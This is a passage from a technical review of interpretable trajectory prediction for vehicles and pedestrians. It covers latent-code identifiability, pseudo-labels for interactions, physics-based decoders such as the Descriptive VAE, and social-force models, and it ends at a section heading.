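Some researchers make the forecast itself easier to read instead of explaining its causes. In *Towards Trustworthy Multi-Modal Motion Prediction*, Carrasco Limeros, Majchrowska and colleagues (2022) trained the predictor DenseTNT to output twelve possible endpoints and added a layer that groups them by lane. Many of the endpoints lie close together and differ only in the car's speed. After grouping, a reader sees two or three intentions, such as keeping the lane or changing it, each with a probability and an ellipse that shows the uncertainty about speed.

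The researchers showed both versions to 39 technical experts. Of these, 87.2% found the grouped version easier to understand, and its average rating was 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for the separate paths. But the original DenseTNT paths came without probabilities, which the same experts had complained about, so the grouping may not be the only reason for the difference.

Like any user study, the survey cannot establish faithfulness. An intention label describes where the forecast goes, so it would be the same whether the model relied on the lane, a neighbour or a coincidence. The grouping also discards endpoints that are off the road or face oncoming traffic. Nearly 7% of DenseTNT's original predictions went against the traffic, and none of the grouped ones did. This makes the output more sensible for a planner, but a developer investigating why the model predicts driving into oncoming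 traffic needs the raw paths.

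## Latent codes learned without labels, and interaction types learned with pseudo-labels

Carrasco Limeros and colleagues wrote their own rule for grouping endpoints into intentions. A more ambitious aim is for the predictor to learn such groupings during training, without labelled scenes. If it has to produce many plausible paths from a small random code, one coordinate of that code might come to control speed and another the side on which a pedestrian passes.

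Social GAN, an early example, predicts pedestrian paths with a generative adversarial network, which trains two networks against each other. A generator turns the observed tracks and a random noise vector *z* into future paths, while a discriminator learns to distinguish those paths from recorded ones. An extra loss encourages the generator to spread its paths out. For a given scene, only *z* can make two forecasts differ, so *z* must encode any alternatives the model can produce.

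Shin (2021), in *Interpretable Multi-Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Using Social GAN and Social GCNN*, a senior thesis at the University of Illinois, explored this vector using the ETH and UCY pedestrian data. Shin reports that one can vary single attributes of the pedestrians' paths without affecting the others, and can identify and control various behaviours this way. This is evidence that changing the code changes the paths, but for a dimension to have a stable name, the same change to *z* should also have the same effect in other scenes. The thesis evaluates its approach with the ADE and the final displacement error (FDE), the distance between the predicted and true positions at the last time step. Both measure accuracy, so neither can establish that a dimension keeps its meaning. Social GAN's encoder takes only the observed tracks as input, so there is no direct way to find which *z*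 belongs to a recorded future and check a proposed name against real behaviour.

### Why no axis is privileged

There is a mathematical reason to doubt that single coordinates of such a code mean anything. Suppose that a model draws *z* from a standard Gaussian in *d* dimensions. Its density is

$$p(z) = (2\pi)^{-d/2} \exp\!\big(-\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert z \rVert^2\big),$$

which depends only on the length of *z*. A rotation *R* changes neither lengths nor volumes, so the rotated vector Rz has the same distribution as *z*. Now take any decoder *G* and build a second one that first undoes the rotation:

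$$\tilde z = Rz \sim \mathcal{N}(0, I), \qquad \tilde G(x, \tilde z) = G(x, R^{-1}\tilde z) = G(x, z)$$

The two models produce the same distribution of paths in every scene, so no amount of data can help choose between them.

For an invented example, let z₁ change a pedestrian's speed by 1 m/s per unit and let z₂ turn the path left by 10 degrees per unit. These axes deserve the names "speed" and "turning". Rotating them by 45 degrees gives

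$$\tilde z_1 = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt 2}, \qquad \tilde z_2 = \frac{z_2 - z_1}{\sqrt 2}$$

Increasing the new first coordinate by one unit makes the pedestrian walk 0.71 m/s faster and turn 7.1 degrees left. Increasing the second by one unit also makes them turn 7.1 degrees left, but they walk 0.71 m/s slower. The forecasts are just as good, but neither coordinate has a simple name any more.

The problem is worse for a trajectory predictor than for a plain image generator. A predictor's decoder also receives the scene *x*, so it can undo a different rotation in each scene. The first latent coordinate could control speed at crossings and turning in car parks without reducing accuracy. Networks tend to treat similar scenes similarly, which probably limits this, but the loss doesn't penalize a coordinate for having different effects in dissimilar scenes.

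Khemakhem, Kingma and colleagues (2019), in *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*, present the rotation argument as a failure of identifiability. A model is identifiable if different parameter settings always produce different data distributions. They show that no model of this kind is identifiable if its prior over *z* is unconditional, meaning it doesn't depend on any other observation. Such a model can learn the correct data distribution even if what it learns about the latent variables is meaningless.

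Rotation matters somewhat more in real variational autoencoders than the argument implies. Their encoders usually output a separate variance for each coordinate and no correlations between coordinates. Rotating the code would often create correlations that such an encoder can't represent, so the loss depends on the choice of axes. According to Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, this pushes the axes towards those of principal component analysis (PCA), which finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data vary along them. The effect requires an encoder that outputs a distribution over *z*, so it doesn't occur in Social GAN, which draws *z* as pure noise.

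Axes of this sort can be readable. *Efficient Virtuoso* (2025) applies PCA directly to driven paths, and 16 components capture over 99.97% of the variance. The paper interprets components as controlling length, speed and curvature, illustrating this with one straight path and one left turn. These names plausibly describe a path's shape, but a car that yields and a car that slows for a speed bump can drive the same path, and PCA on paths alone would give them the same code.

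### How much depends on the random seed

Replacing the Gaussian prior doesn't solve the problem, even though most other distributions, unlike a Gaussian, change under rotation. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that, for any prior with two or more independent continuous coordinates, infinitely many one-to-one functions *f* leave the distribution of *z* unchanged but make every new coordinate depend on every old one. So if one model assigns a separate meaning to each coordinate, an equivalent model mixes all of them, and the two can't be distinguished from the data.

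The theorem covers arbitrary models and data, but Locatello and colleagues stress that learning separate factors may still be possible in practice, because real data have structure and a method's built-in preferences may suit that structure. To test this, they trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets with known factors, such as the position and shape of a drawn object. They used six variants of the variational autoencoder, all designed to give each factor its own coordinate, with six regularisation strengths and 50 random seeds for each strength. They scored the models with six measures of how well the code separated the factors.

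On average, the choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in these scores. Variant and regularisation strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the remaining 41%. A run with a bad setting could score higher than a run with a good one because of the seed alone.

Good runs were also hard to pick out without labels. Quantities that need no labels, such as the reconstruction error, had no consistent relation to the scores. Choosing the settings that had scored best elsewhere did at least as well as a random choice 80.7% of the time with a new seed but the same dataset and measure. With a different dataset and measure, the figure was 54.9%, little better than chance.

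These results came from image models, and the exact percentages may not carry over to traffic. But the selection problem is likely to be worse for traffic, because recorded traffic has no list of true factors to score against. A researcher who finds a clean "speed" coordinate in one trained predictor may have had a lucky random seed. Retraining the model a few times would be an easy check. Jost and colleagues found a similar instability when they examined which neighbours had helped a forecast, as the results barely agreed across five copies of one predictor.

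### Side information that fixes the axes

Khemakhem and colleagues also show how to restore identifiability by letting the prior depend on an additional observed variable *u*, such as a class label or a time index, and requiring the coordinates of *z* to be independent given *u*.

The earlier pedestrian code shows why this helps. Let *u* be the kind of place, and suppose that speed varies more on promenades and turning varies more in squares:

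| Place | Variance of z₁ (speed) | Variance of z₂ (turning) | Covariance after a 45-degree rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promenade | 4 | 1 | −1.5 |
| Square | 1 | 4 | +1.5 |

The rotated coordinates are correlated in both places, which violates the model, so the data now rule out that rotation. With enough variation of this kind, the method recovers the original factors up to order and a separate rescaling of each. On artificial data with five factors and 40 conditions, the recovered factors had an average correlation above 95% with the true ones. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants failed to recover them.

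A label *u* does not determine the axes of Gaussian factors if it shifts only their means and not their variances, because the factors can still be rotated. A "promenade" label that only indicated faster walking on average would therefore be insufficient.

The guarantee also depends on ideal conditions, which *I Don't Need u* (2021) lists as infinite data, an infinitely flexible model, an encoder able to represent the true distribution of *z*, and training that reaches the global optimum. A more basic obstacle for trajectory predictors is that the theorem assumes the decoder receives only *z*. A typical conditional predictor gives the scene to the prior, where it seems to serve as *u*, but also to the decoder, which can then undo a different transformation in each scene. Hiding the scene from the decoder would prevent this, but *z* would then have to encode the starting speed and the road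 layout as well as the driver's choice.

The latent axes can also be fixed without labels. *Hidden Markov Nonlinear ICA* (2020) assumes that the data switch between hidden states over time, which suits trajectories because they are time series. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* (2022) replaces the single Gaussian prior with a mixture of Gaussians and uses a decoder built from ReLU units. Its basic result identifies the latent variables only up to an affine transformation, which still allows rotations, so naming individual axes requires the paper's stronger assumptions. Neumeier and colleagues instead fix the meanings of the latent variables with equations in the decoder.

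Perfect recovery of the latent factors would mean that a second training run should find the same factors, but a researcher would still have to work out what they stood for and name them. Recovery also assumes that there are independent factors to recover. Speed and turning may not be independent, because drivers slow down to turn.

### Discrete codes and their numbering

Some predictors use a code that takes one of a few values instead of a continuous vector. *IntTrajSim* (2025), which predicts vehicles at intersections with traffic lights, uses 25 values. The model's forecast is a weighted sum over them:

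$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{z=1}^{25} p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

The 25 latent values can't be rotated, but their order is arbitrary because the model sums over them. Swapping values 3 and 17 throughout the model doesn't change its forecasts. *Deep Discrete Encoders* (2025) calls this "label switching" and proves identifiability for a family of discrete models only up to such swaps.

Here too, a conditional decoder can number the code's values differently in every scene. A single renumbering shared by all scenes would be harmless, because a researcher could inspect each value once and name it. *IntTrajSim* motivates its code with the example of drivers at a red light, who may brake early, brake late or not stop at all. Those alternatives make no sense at a green light, so the same 25 values have to stand for something else. Value 3 could mean "brakes early" in one scene and "turns right" in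 another.

### Constant and changing features of a relationship

Dax, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangled Neural Relational Inference for Interpretable Motion Prediction*, looked for meanings in the relationships between road users rather than in a code for a whole future path. Their predictor is a variational autoencoder that represents agents as nodes of a graph. An earlier model, dNRI, infers whether two agents interact, and theirs adds a vector of features describing the interaction. For example, if two particles are joined by a spring, dNRI can detect the spring but can't represent its stiffness.

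The researchers then split these vectors into a constant part and a part that can change over time. They average 16 of the features over the observed time steps and use that average at every step, so those features can only describe lasting aspects of the relationship. This method, which they call pair matching, uses no labels, and they describe the resulting features as "occasionally" interpretable by humans.

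They tested the split on professional basketball, on 31-joint motion capture of a walking person, and on inD, drone recordings of traffic at four German intersections. They also tested the inD models on roundabouts from a related dataset. The table gives minADE in metres over 20 sampled forecasts.

| Test data | dNRI | With interaction features | With 16 features held constant |
|---|---|---|---|
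| Basketball | 0.802 | 0.547 | 0.381 |
| Walking | 0.145 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
| Intersections | 0.561 | 0.486 | 0.558 |
| Roundabouts, trained on intersections | 4.831 | 4.958 | 4.384 |

Holding features constant cut the error by 30% in basketball and by 12% on the unfamiliar roundabouts. But it made forecasts slightly worse for walking and cancelled most of the gain at intersections.

Most of the features that are easy to interpret come from walking. One constant feature links the left foot and knee to the right hand and shoulder, and another links the right foot to the left hand and shoulder, which fits the way people swing their arms. A feature that links the upper body to the front leg "might encode weight shifting". At the intersections, features are large between two moving vehicles and near zero between two parked ones.

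Dax and colleagues based these interpretations on plots of the features. They did not test the names on unselected data, edit the features to see whether the forecast changed as expected, or ask other people to name them. The intersection pattern could reflect speed alone. They write that disentangling always improves interpretability, but they did not measure it.

The split separates constant features from changing ones, but it doesn't separate the 16 constant features from one another, although the word "disentangled" suggests it does. Mixing those features still gives 16 constant features, and a learned decoder can undo the mixing. So if a single feature links the left foot to the right hand, another training run might not produce such a feature, even if the 16 features together carried the same information.

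In basketball, the richer features also made the model's interaction graph less readable. dNRI connected 68% of possible pairs of agents, so its graph showed which agents mattered to each other and which didn't. The new model connected every pair. The researchers take this to mean that all the interactions are relevant, which may be true, but a graph that connects every pair can't show how one interaction differs from another. Any distinction between a close defender and a distant teammate is now in the unnamed features.

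On simulated springs, Dax and colleagues used labels instead and trained some features to match the known stiffness of each spring. The intended meaning of those features is clear, and a reader can check them against the true values.

### Clusters of pedestrian interactions and who named them

Shi (2026), in *Learn to Quantify Social Interaction with Constraints for Pedestrian Walking*, proposes a pedestrian predictor that sorts interactions into types while it learns to forecast. At every time step, the model assigns each neighbour of the target pedestrian one of three codes, which the paper calls modes, based on the neighbour's position and velocity relative to the target. An extra loss pulls together the internal features of interactions with the same code and spreads the different codes apart. Shi fixes the number of codes at three in advance, arguing that people who must decide quickly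 in a crowd rely on a few simple categories.

The model outputs only the numbers 1, 2 and 3. To interpret them, Shi defined four scenarios from common sense: two people approaching head-on at close range, walking side by side, approaching from far away, and walking away from each other. Shi then counted how often each code occurred in each scenario. Code 3 occurred mainly in close head-on encounters, so Shi named it "aggressive" interaction. Code 2 was concentrated among people walking side by side, so Shi named it "mild". Code 1 was spread fairly evenly over all four scenarios, and Shi recommends reading it as little or no interaction.

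Training produced the clusters, and Shi named them, having sorted interactions into aggressive, mild and none before looking at any clusters. The counts do test covariation, and they are better evidence than a few selected pictures. But the scenarios differ in distance and direction, which the model uses to assign the codes. "Someone close is coming towards the target" describes code 3 as well as "aggressive" does and assumes much less. Shi's analysis supports this simpler description, since the neighbour was more often in front, closer, and moving faster relative to the target when a pair switched from code 2 to code 3.

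The name for code 1 is the least convincing. If the code meant "no interaction", it should be common among people walking away from each other and rare in close head-on encounters, but it was spread evenly. One could test the name by changing code 3 to code 1 in a head-on encounter and checking whether the forecast pedestrian stops stepping aside.

The accuracy results are also mixed. With one sampled forecast per pedestrian, the average ADE was 0.58 m when an attention mechanism replaced the codes, 0.41 m with the codes, and 0.46 m with the codes and the clustering loss. In this comparison, the codes improved accuracy, but adding the clustering loss reduced it, although Shi writes that the loss improves accuracy.

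Similar doubts apply to the planner *LAP* (2025). The paper reports that its latent codes form well-separated groups by driving intent. But the intent labels came from k-means clustering, which sorted 100,000 driven paths into ten clusters by similarity. The latent codes encode the same kinds of paths, so similar paths would be expected to have similar codes. The paper did not compare the ten clusters with intentions that a person would recognise.

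### Posterior collapse in interaction models

Before interpreting a latent code, one has to check that the model uses it. In posterior collapse, the decoder ignores *z*, and trajectory predictors have a variant of this problem. *Exploring Social Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoder for Interaction Modeling* (Tang, Zhan and Tomizuka, 2021) found that a typical multi-agent variational autoencoder tends to ignore the neighbours' past behaviour.

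They trace this to the encoder's access to the target's true future during training. That future already reflects what the neighbours did, so the model can reconstruct it without learning anything about them. During forecasting, the true future is missing and the neighbours' tracks would have been useful. A fixed prior makes this worse, because the Kullback–Leibler term then penalises any information that *z* carries about the neighbours. Reducing the weight of this term, a common remedy for ordinary collapse, may only make the model rely more on the true future.

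Tang and colleagues make the prior depend on the scene, so that information about neighbours is no longer penalised. They also train a second decoder that only receives values of *z* drawn from the prior. These values contain no information from the true future, so the decoder has to use the neighbours. These measures reduced the problem in their experiments on real data. A similar failure might explain some of the near-zero neighbour scores that Makansi and colleagues found, although the predictors they tested did use neighbours in basketball.

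### Interaction types defined by pseudo-labels

Several of the same researchers encountered ordinary posterior collapse in a later predictor and used labels to fix it. *Domain Knowledge Driven Pseudo Labels for Interpretable Goal-Conditioned Interactive Trajectory Prediction* (Sun, Tang and colleagues, 2022) forecasts two interacting vehicles together, because separate forecasts can have both cars entering a junction at once or both waiting.

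Their predictor first scores many points that each vehicle might reach, called goals, and keeps the best 65 for each. It then estimates the probability of each of the 4,225 pairs of goals and fills in the paths to those goals. A discrete code *z* influences the pair probabilities. The researchers wanted different values of *z* to represent different interactions, such as "A yields to B" and "B yields to A".

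The first test used a simulation in which two cars approach the same point and one must yield. Without extra help, the model put all the probability on one value of *z*. It still forecast both outcomes correctly, because the decoder could represent the whole distribution by itself.

Sun and colleagues explain that training had difficulty escaping this state because the loss treats goal pairs as numbered classes, and only their frequencies matter. For example, the loss does not reflect that "A stops 2 m before the junction while B crosses" is more like "A stops 3 m before the junction while B crosses" than like "A crosses while B stops". Exchanging two equally frequent pairs leaves the loss unchanged, so the model gets little guidance about which pairs belong under the same code. This resembles the rotation problem, where the loss also does not distinguish meaningful groupings from meaningless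 ones.

The remedy is to tell the model which pairs are alike. For each true goal pair *j*, the researchers compute a pseudo-label, a list of numbers between 0 and 1 that rates how similar every candidate pair *i* is to it. They use three kinds:

- Distance labels fall off smoothly as the goals of *i* move away from those of *j*.
- Marginal labels are 1 if the two pairs share a goal for one of the vehicles, and 0 otherwise.
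- Interaction labels are 1 if the two pairs agree on chosen features of the interaction, and 0 otherwise.

For the third kind, they use two yes-or-no features. One is whether the straight lines between the vehicles' successive goals cross, which suggests a conflict. The other is whether the first vehicle's line is longer than the second's, since they reason that a vehicle with the right of way should be faster on average than one that yields.

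The training loss then gains a term for the pseudo-labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{total} = \mathcal{L}_{CVAE} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim q}\big[ f\big(\hat y_j,\ p(\cdot \mid x, z)\big) \big]$$

Here ŷ_j is the pseudo-label for the true goal pair, p(· | x, z) is the decoder's distribution over goal pairs for one value of *z*, α sets the weight of the new term, and *f* measures the mismatch. For interaction labels, written as a quantity to minimise, it is

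$$f = -\sum_{i:\ \hat y_{j,i} = 0} \log\big(1 - p(g_i \mid x, z)\big)$$

This penalises the model for assigning probability to any goal pair g_i whose interaction features differ from those of the true pair. If B yielded in the recording, the code the encoder selected for that recording should not produce futures in which A yields. Other codes can still produce such futures, so the model can still predict unusual outcomes such as collisions.

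In the simulation, each kind of pseudo-label was enough to separate the two outcomes. The researchers then tested the method on pairs of vehicles in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, using 1 second of observed motion to forecast up to 8 seconds ahead. The errors below are in metres, cover both vehicles, and are averaged over three forecast lengths. The model draws either 8 or 120 samples and condenses them into six forecasts.

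| Scenes | Samples | Pseudo-labels | minADE | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20,000 | 120 | None | 1.58 | 3.44 |
| All 20,000 | 120 | All three kinds | 1.55 | 3.33 |
| All 20,000 | 8 | None | 1.98 | 4.28 |
| All 20,000 | 8 | All three kinds | 1.89 | 4.09 |
| 351 with crossing goal lines | 8 | None | 1.89 | 4.11 |
| 351 with crossing goal lines | 8 | Distance and marginal | 1.88 | 4.02 |
| 351 with crossing goal lines | 8 | All three kinds | 1.76 | 3.78 |

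The benefit is small overall and larger when the model may draw only a few samples. This makes sense, because eight samples from a model with an uninformative code can easily all describe the same outcome. In the strongly interactive scenes, the minADE fell by 7%, nearly all of it due to the interaction labels. Sun and colleagues evaluated each model three times. The minADE had a standard deviation of 0.06 m without pseudo-labels and 0.02 m with all three kinds, so the gain of 0.13 m exceeds the usual variation, but three runs are few. They also chose the 351 scenes using one of the features that the interaction labels use, so those labels should help most in these scenes.

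The pseudo-labels also prevented collapse in most but not all cases. In selected scenes, the forecasts for the two most probable values of *z* looked alike without pseudo-labels. With them, switching between the two values changed the vehicles' speeds in one scene, who went first in another, and the route in a third.

The codes therefore affect the forecasts, but "code 1" can mean different things in different scenes. The pseudo-labels specify which futures in a scene should share a code, but not which code to use for "A yields". The definitions of the interaction features stay fixed, so a user can apply those features to the forecasts for each code to see whether A or B is expected to yield in that scene. To give each code a constant meaning, one could assign it a label during training, as Dax and colleagues did with spring stiffness, or use words as the codes, as some other predictors do.

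Because the meanings are defined in advance, the model isn't trained to separate interactions that fall under the same definition. The two features also only approximate right of way. A slow lorry with priority may travel less far than the car that yields to it, and the label would then be wrong about which vehicle yielded. Because both features depend only on where the vehicles go, a car that stops for another car and one that stops for a red light can receive the same label. A code that separates stopping from driving on would satisfy the training loss in both cases, even if a user read it as "yielding".

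## The Descriptive Variational Autoencoder: a decoder that fixes what each latent means

Replacing the learned decoder with equations fixes the meaning of each latent more directly than pseudo-labels do. Neumeier and colleagues did this in 2021 with the Descriptive Variational Autoencoder (DVAE), which predicts the trajectories of vehicles on motorways. Its encoder is an ordinary neural network that turns the observed traffic into three numbers. Its decoder has no learned parameters and computes the path from those numbers with formulas for how cars move.

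The DVAE's decoder is a fixed formula. Unlike a learned decoder, it can't undo a rotation of the latent axes, so each latent factor has the same role in the formula for the path in every scene. With a learned decoder, someone has to work out what the factors mean after training. *Evaluating Physical Consistency and Plausibility in Generative Scenario Models for Autonomous Driving* (Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, 2026) did this for an autoencoder that generates motorway manoeuvres for testing and does not forecast. Linear probes on its ten latent factors explained at least 94% of the variance in the starting and final speeds, but at most 11% of the variance in the durations of a manoeuvre's phases.

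### Three latents and two equations

The DVAE treats motion along the road and across it separately. Let v₀ be the car's last observed speed, *t* the time since the forecast began and *T* the length of the forecast. The distance travelled along the road is

$$\hat x(t) = v_0 t + \tfrac{1}{2} z_1 t^2,$$

so z₁ is a constant longitudinal acceleration. For the sideways position, the decoder uses an S-shaped curve, because a lane change starts gently, speeds up and levels off:

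$$\hat y(t) = \lambda\big[S(\mu\tau) - S(\mu\tau_0)\big], \qquad S(u) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}, \qquad \tau = t - \tfrac{T}{2}, \quad \tau_0 = -\tfrac{T}{2}$$

Here λ = z₂ is the amplitude and μ = exp(z₃) is the steepness. Subtracting the second term makes the path start at zero. Positive λ means a move to the left. The exponential keeps μ positive. If μ could be negative, the sign of λ would no longer distinguish left from right, because (λ, μ) and (−λ, −μ) give the same path.

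In a 5-second forecast, a car starting at 30 m/s with z₁ = −1 m/s² travels 150 − 12.5 = 137.5 m forward. The formula for its final lateral position simplifies to λ·tanh(μT/4). With λ = 3.5 and μ = 1, the car moves 2.97 m sideways, which is most of a lane width. If μ is 0.25 instead, it moves only 1.06 m, because the forecast covers only the middle of a much longer S-curve.

Neumeier and colleagues write that the absolute value of λ indicates how far the vehicle moves sideways. Their equations fix what each latent does, but according to those equations, this description of λ is only true for steep curves. In general, λ is the distance between the two ends of the full S-curve, and a 5-second window may show little of that distance. When μ is small, the path is nearly a straight line whose slope depends on the product λμ, so doubling λ and halving μ barely changes the path.

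### How the equations train the encoder

Nobody has to label accelerations or lane changes, because the decoder's formulas are differentiable. Training measures the squared error between the computed path and the recorded one, and the following slopes show how each latent would have to change to reduce it:

$$\frac{\partial \hat x}{\partial z_1} = \tfrac{1}{2}t^2, \qquad \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z_2} = S(\mu\tau) - S(\mu\tau_0), \qquad \frac{\partial \hat y}{\partial z_3} = \lambda\mu\big[\tau S'(\mu\tau) - \tau_0 S'(\mu\tau_0)\big]$$

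Suppose the car in the example actually travelled 140 m. At 5 s, the first slope is 12.5 m per unit of z₁, so raising z₁ from −1 to −0.8 would close the 2.5 m gap. Backpropagation adjusts the encoder's weights in that direction, so similar traffic will then produce a slightly higher z₁. The encoder can only reduce the error by outputting numbers that work as an acceleration, an amplitude and a steepness.

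The slopes also show where the meanings are weak. The third slope is proportional to λ, so when a car stays in its lane and λ is close to zero, the recording contains almost no information about μ. The first grows with the square of time, so late positions dominate z₁. If a car brakes at 2 m/s² for two seconds and then holds its speed, the constant acceleration that best fits its path is about −1.5 m/s², although its actual acceleration was −2 m/s² and then zero.

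Another approach is to fit the parameters to recorded paths first and then use them as labels. Cao, Shi and Xu (2025), in *SAM-LLM*, trained a language model to output four such parameters for lane changes, including the lateral displacement, the duration and the initial lateral velocity. Its sideways error for left lane changes was slightly lower than that of versions of the same model that output coordinates (0.29 m against 0.30 and 0.33 m), and its error along the road was slightly higher (1.54 m against 1.48 and 1.38 m). These parameter names also need to be checked against the equation, because the "initial lateral velocity" cancels out of the printed formula for the sideways speed at the start, which depends only on the displacement and the duration.

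### The motorway experiment

Neumeier and colleagues tested the DVAE on highD, a public dataset of traffic on German motorways. They used 130,000 samples, split equally among left lane changes, right lane changes and lane keeping, and trained on two thirds of them. The encoder received 3 seconds of motion for the target and up to eight neighbours, and the model forecast the next 5 seconds.

The DVAE was compared with three alternatives. The first was an ordinary variational autoencoder with the same encoder but a learned decoder, which raised the number of trainable parameters from the DVAE's 30,020 to 214,613. The second, the DeAE, kept the DVAE's equations but was a plain autoencoder, so its encoder output three numbers directly instead of a distribution. The third assumed constant velocity.

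For all three learned models, the sideways error was about 2.85 m or less in 95% of forecasts, and all three were almost 50% more accurate than constant velocity. The ordinary autoencoder was only slightly better than the other two, so the equations barely reduced accuracy in this comparison. But 2.85 m is most of a lane's width, and the researchers did not evaluate the error along the road, which they considered easier to predict.

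A simple rule can also classify manoeuvres from the latents. It returns "keep lane" if μ is below 0.25 or |λ| is below 0.85, and otherwise uses the sign of λ to give the direction. Each cell below shows the share of recorded manoeuvres, first for the DVAE and then for the DeAE.

| Recorded manoeuvre | Classified left | Classified keep lane | Classified right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left lane change | 0.71 / 0.87 | 0.28 / 0.11 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
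| Keep lane | 0.10 / 0.26 | 0.79 / 0.58 | 0.11 / 0.16 |
| Right lane change | 0.00 / 0.02 | 0.21 / 0.15 | 0.79 / 0.83 |

Both versions are right 76% of the time on average, but the DeAE misclassifies 42% of lane keepers as lane changers. Neumeier and colleagues credit the variational loss, which helps the DVAE learn the boundaries between manoeuvres by constraining the distribution of the latents. The prior may also contribute to the difference. The DVAE's prior for λ is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1, so the loss penalises a λ of 3.5 heavily. This would pull forecasts towards lane keeping, and the DVAE does miss more lane changes than the DeAE.

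The balanced data also make both models look better than they would in ordinary traffic. In NGSIM, a comparable American dataset, about 96% of scenes show a car keeping its lane. If the DVAE's error rates stayed the same with that proportion, only about 12% of the lane changes it predicted would actually occur.

### Checking a forecast through λ

Naming the latents lets an engineer write rules for them. Neumeier and colleagues fitted their curve to recorded paths and found that λ usually lies between −7.5 and 7.5. They propose rejecting any forecast with |λ| of 8 or more as unrealistic for normal motorway driving.

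Because the effect of λ depends on μ, this check can wrongly reject some forecasts and wrongly accept others. A slow drift of 2.97 m into the next lane over 5 seconds, with μ = 0.25, needs λ = 9.8. The rule would reject this forecast, although the manoeuvre is ordinary. A forecast with λ = 7 and μ = 5 would pass, but the car would need a peak sideways acceleration of about 17 m/s², more than twice the limit of 0.8 g that Mammen and colleagues use for tyres on dry asphalt. A rule that limits the computed acceleration would avoid both mistakes. Neumeier and colleagues mention rules that relate the latents to each other, or that check whether the path stays on the road, but they don't test any of them.

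### What the three numbers leave out

The equations show exactly how z₁, λ and μ produce the path, but not why the encoder output −1 m/s². Explaining that value would require attributing it to the neighbours or examining the inside of the encoder. Neumeier and colleagues therefore call their model partially interpretable.

The formulas also suit only motorways. A single S-curve cannot represent a left turn, a stop followed by a restart, or an overtaking manoeuvre in which the car returns to its lane. In the experiment, the DVAE output only one path, using the mean of each latent, so it could not predict staying in lane and changing lanes as alternative outcomes.

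The baselines were weak. The researchers say they did not aim to beat the best predictors of the time, so the experiment compares equations with one small learned decoder rather than with a strong unconstrained model.

### The same group drops the equations

Later work by the same group provided a stronger comparison. *A Multidimensional Graph Fourier Transformation Neural Network for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (Neumeier, Tollkühn and colleagues, 2023) kept the three-parameter decoder but gave it a better encoder, GFTNN, which represents the vehicles and time steps as a graph and separates slow from fast variations in their motion. The decoder as printed omits the exponential, so the sign of the amplitude alone no longer gives the direction. *Prediction and Interpretation of Vehicle Trajectories in the Graph Spectral Domain* (Neumeier, Dorn and colleagues, 2023) then dropped the equations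 of motion because they restricted the paths the model could produce.

The table gives the ADE in metres for 5-second forecasts and includes CS-LSTM, an established recurrent predictor, for comparison. The researchers extracted 9,000 scenarios from highD but only 1,100 from NGSIM.

| Predictor | Equations of motion | highD | NGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GFTNN | Yes | 1.04 | 3.08 |
| GFTNNv2 | No | 0.72 | 8.91 |
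| CS-LSTM | No | 2.88 | 8.65 |

Removing the equations cut the error by 31% when data was plentiful but nearly tripled it when data was scarce. Neumeier and colleagues explain that the equations limit the possible solutions, which helps a model generalise from few examples. The two versions differ in more than the decoder, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the equations. Still, CS-LSTM does not beat either version on highD, which suggests that the encoder matters at least as much as the decoder.

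These papers also report the 2021 autoencoder's ADE, which is 4.21 m on highD and 3.45 m on NGSIM. One labels the model "VAE" and the other "DVAE", and its parameter count of 253,736 matches neither of the 2021 models. So it is unclear whether this is the version with equations, although the second paper treats it as that version.

### Named forces in pedestrian forecasts

Pedestrians don't follow S-curves, but older simulations describe them as particles pushed and pulled by "social forces". *Human Trajectory Prediction via Neural Social Physics* (2022) put such forces into a learned predictor, NSP-SFM. According to the review *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025), its networks predict force parameters that people would otherwise tune by hand. Yue, Manocha and Wang (2023), in *Human Trajectory Forecasting with Explainable Behavioral Uncertainty*, extended it to BNSP-SFM,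 which also estimates how certain each force is. It computes each new position from the current position *p* and velocity *v*:

$$p_{t+\Delta t} = p_t + v_t\,\Delta t + (F_{goal} + F_{col} + F_{env})\,\Delta t^2 + \varepsilon$$

The goal force pulls the pedestrian towards a destination, the collision force pushes them away from other people, and the environment force pushes them away from obstacles. The goal force is

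$$F_{goal} = k_{goal}\left(\frac{p_{dest} - p_t}{t_{left}} - v_t\right)$$

Someone with 6 m to go in 4 seconds needs to walk at 1.5 m/s. If they are walking at 1.2 m/s, the term in brackets is 0.3 m/s forwards, and k_goal determines how strongly the model corrects for this difference.

The choice of inputs helps keep these names accurate. The network that sets k_goal receives the pedestrian's own motion and destination but no information about neighbours, so it can't directly adjust the goal force to avoid people. The researchers also train the forces first and freeze them before training ε, a learned correction for whatever the forces miss. However, the model draws each *k* from a Gaussian, so a strength can be negative, which would turn "repulsion" into attraction.

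BNSP-SFM was at least as accurate as predictors without forces on the standard benchmarks. With 20 sampled paths on the Stanford Drone Dataset, its best path had an ADE of 6.46 pixels, compared with 7.12 for the best predictor without forces. On the ETH-UCY pedestrian data, its ADE was 0.16 m, compared with 0.18 m. The paper's headline gain of "up to" 50% comes from a different protocol, which samples 20 positions at every time step and so gives a model far more chances to come close to the true path.

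But nearly all of this accuracy comes from the goal force. With that force alone, the error was 6.52 pixels, and adding the collision and environment forces reduced it by only 1%. The destination comes from a separate, pre-trained network that has no readable factors. The goal force can therefore explain why the model forecasts that a pedestrian will cross the square, but not why the network chose that destination, which is the more interesting question. Yue and colleagues report that the model fails in two cases, when the destination is wrong and when a pedestrian suddenly stops, because the goal force then makes the forecast overshoot the destination and circle around it.

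The collision force matters more in crowds. The researchers simulated 200 people in a scene that never held more than 11 at once. Averaged over three time intervals, the collision rates of S-CSR and Y-net, two learned predictors without forces, were 4 and 15 times that of BNSP-SFM.

### Kinematic limits and a rule for attention

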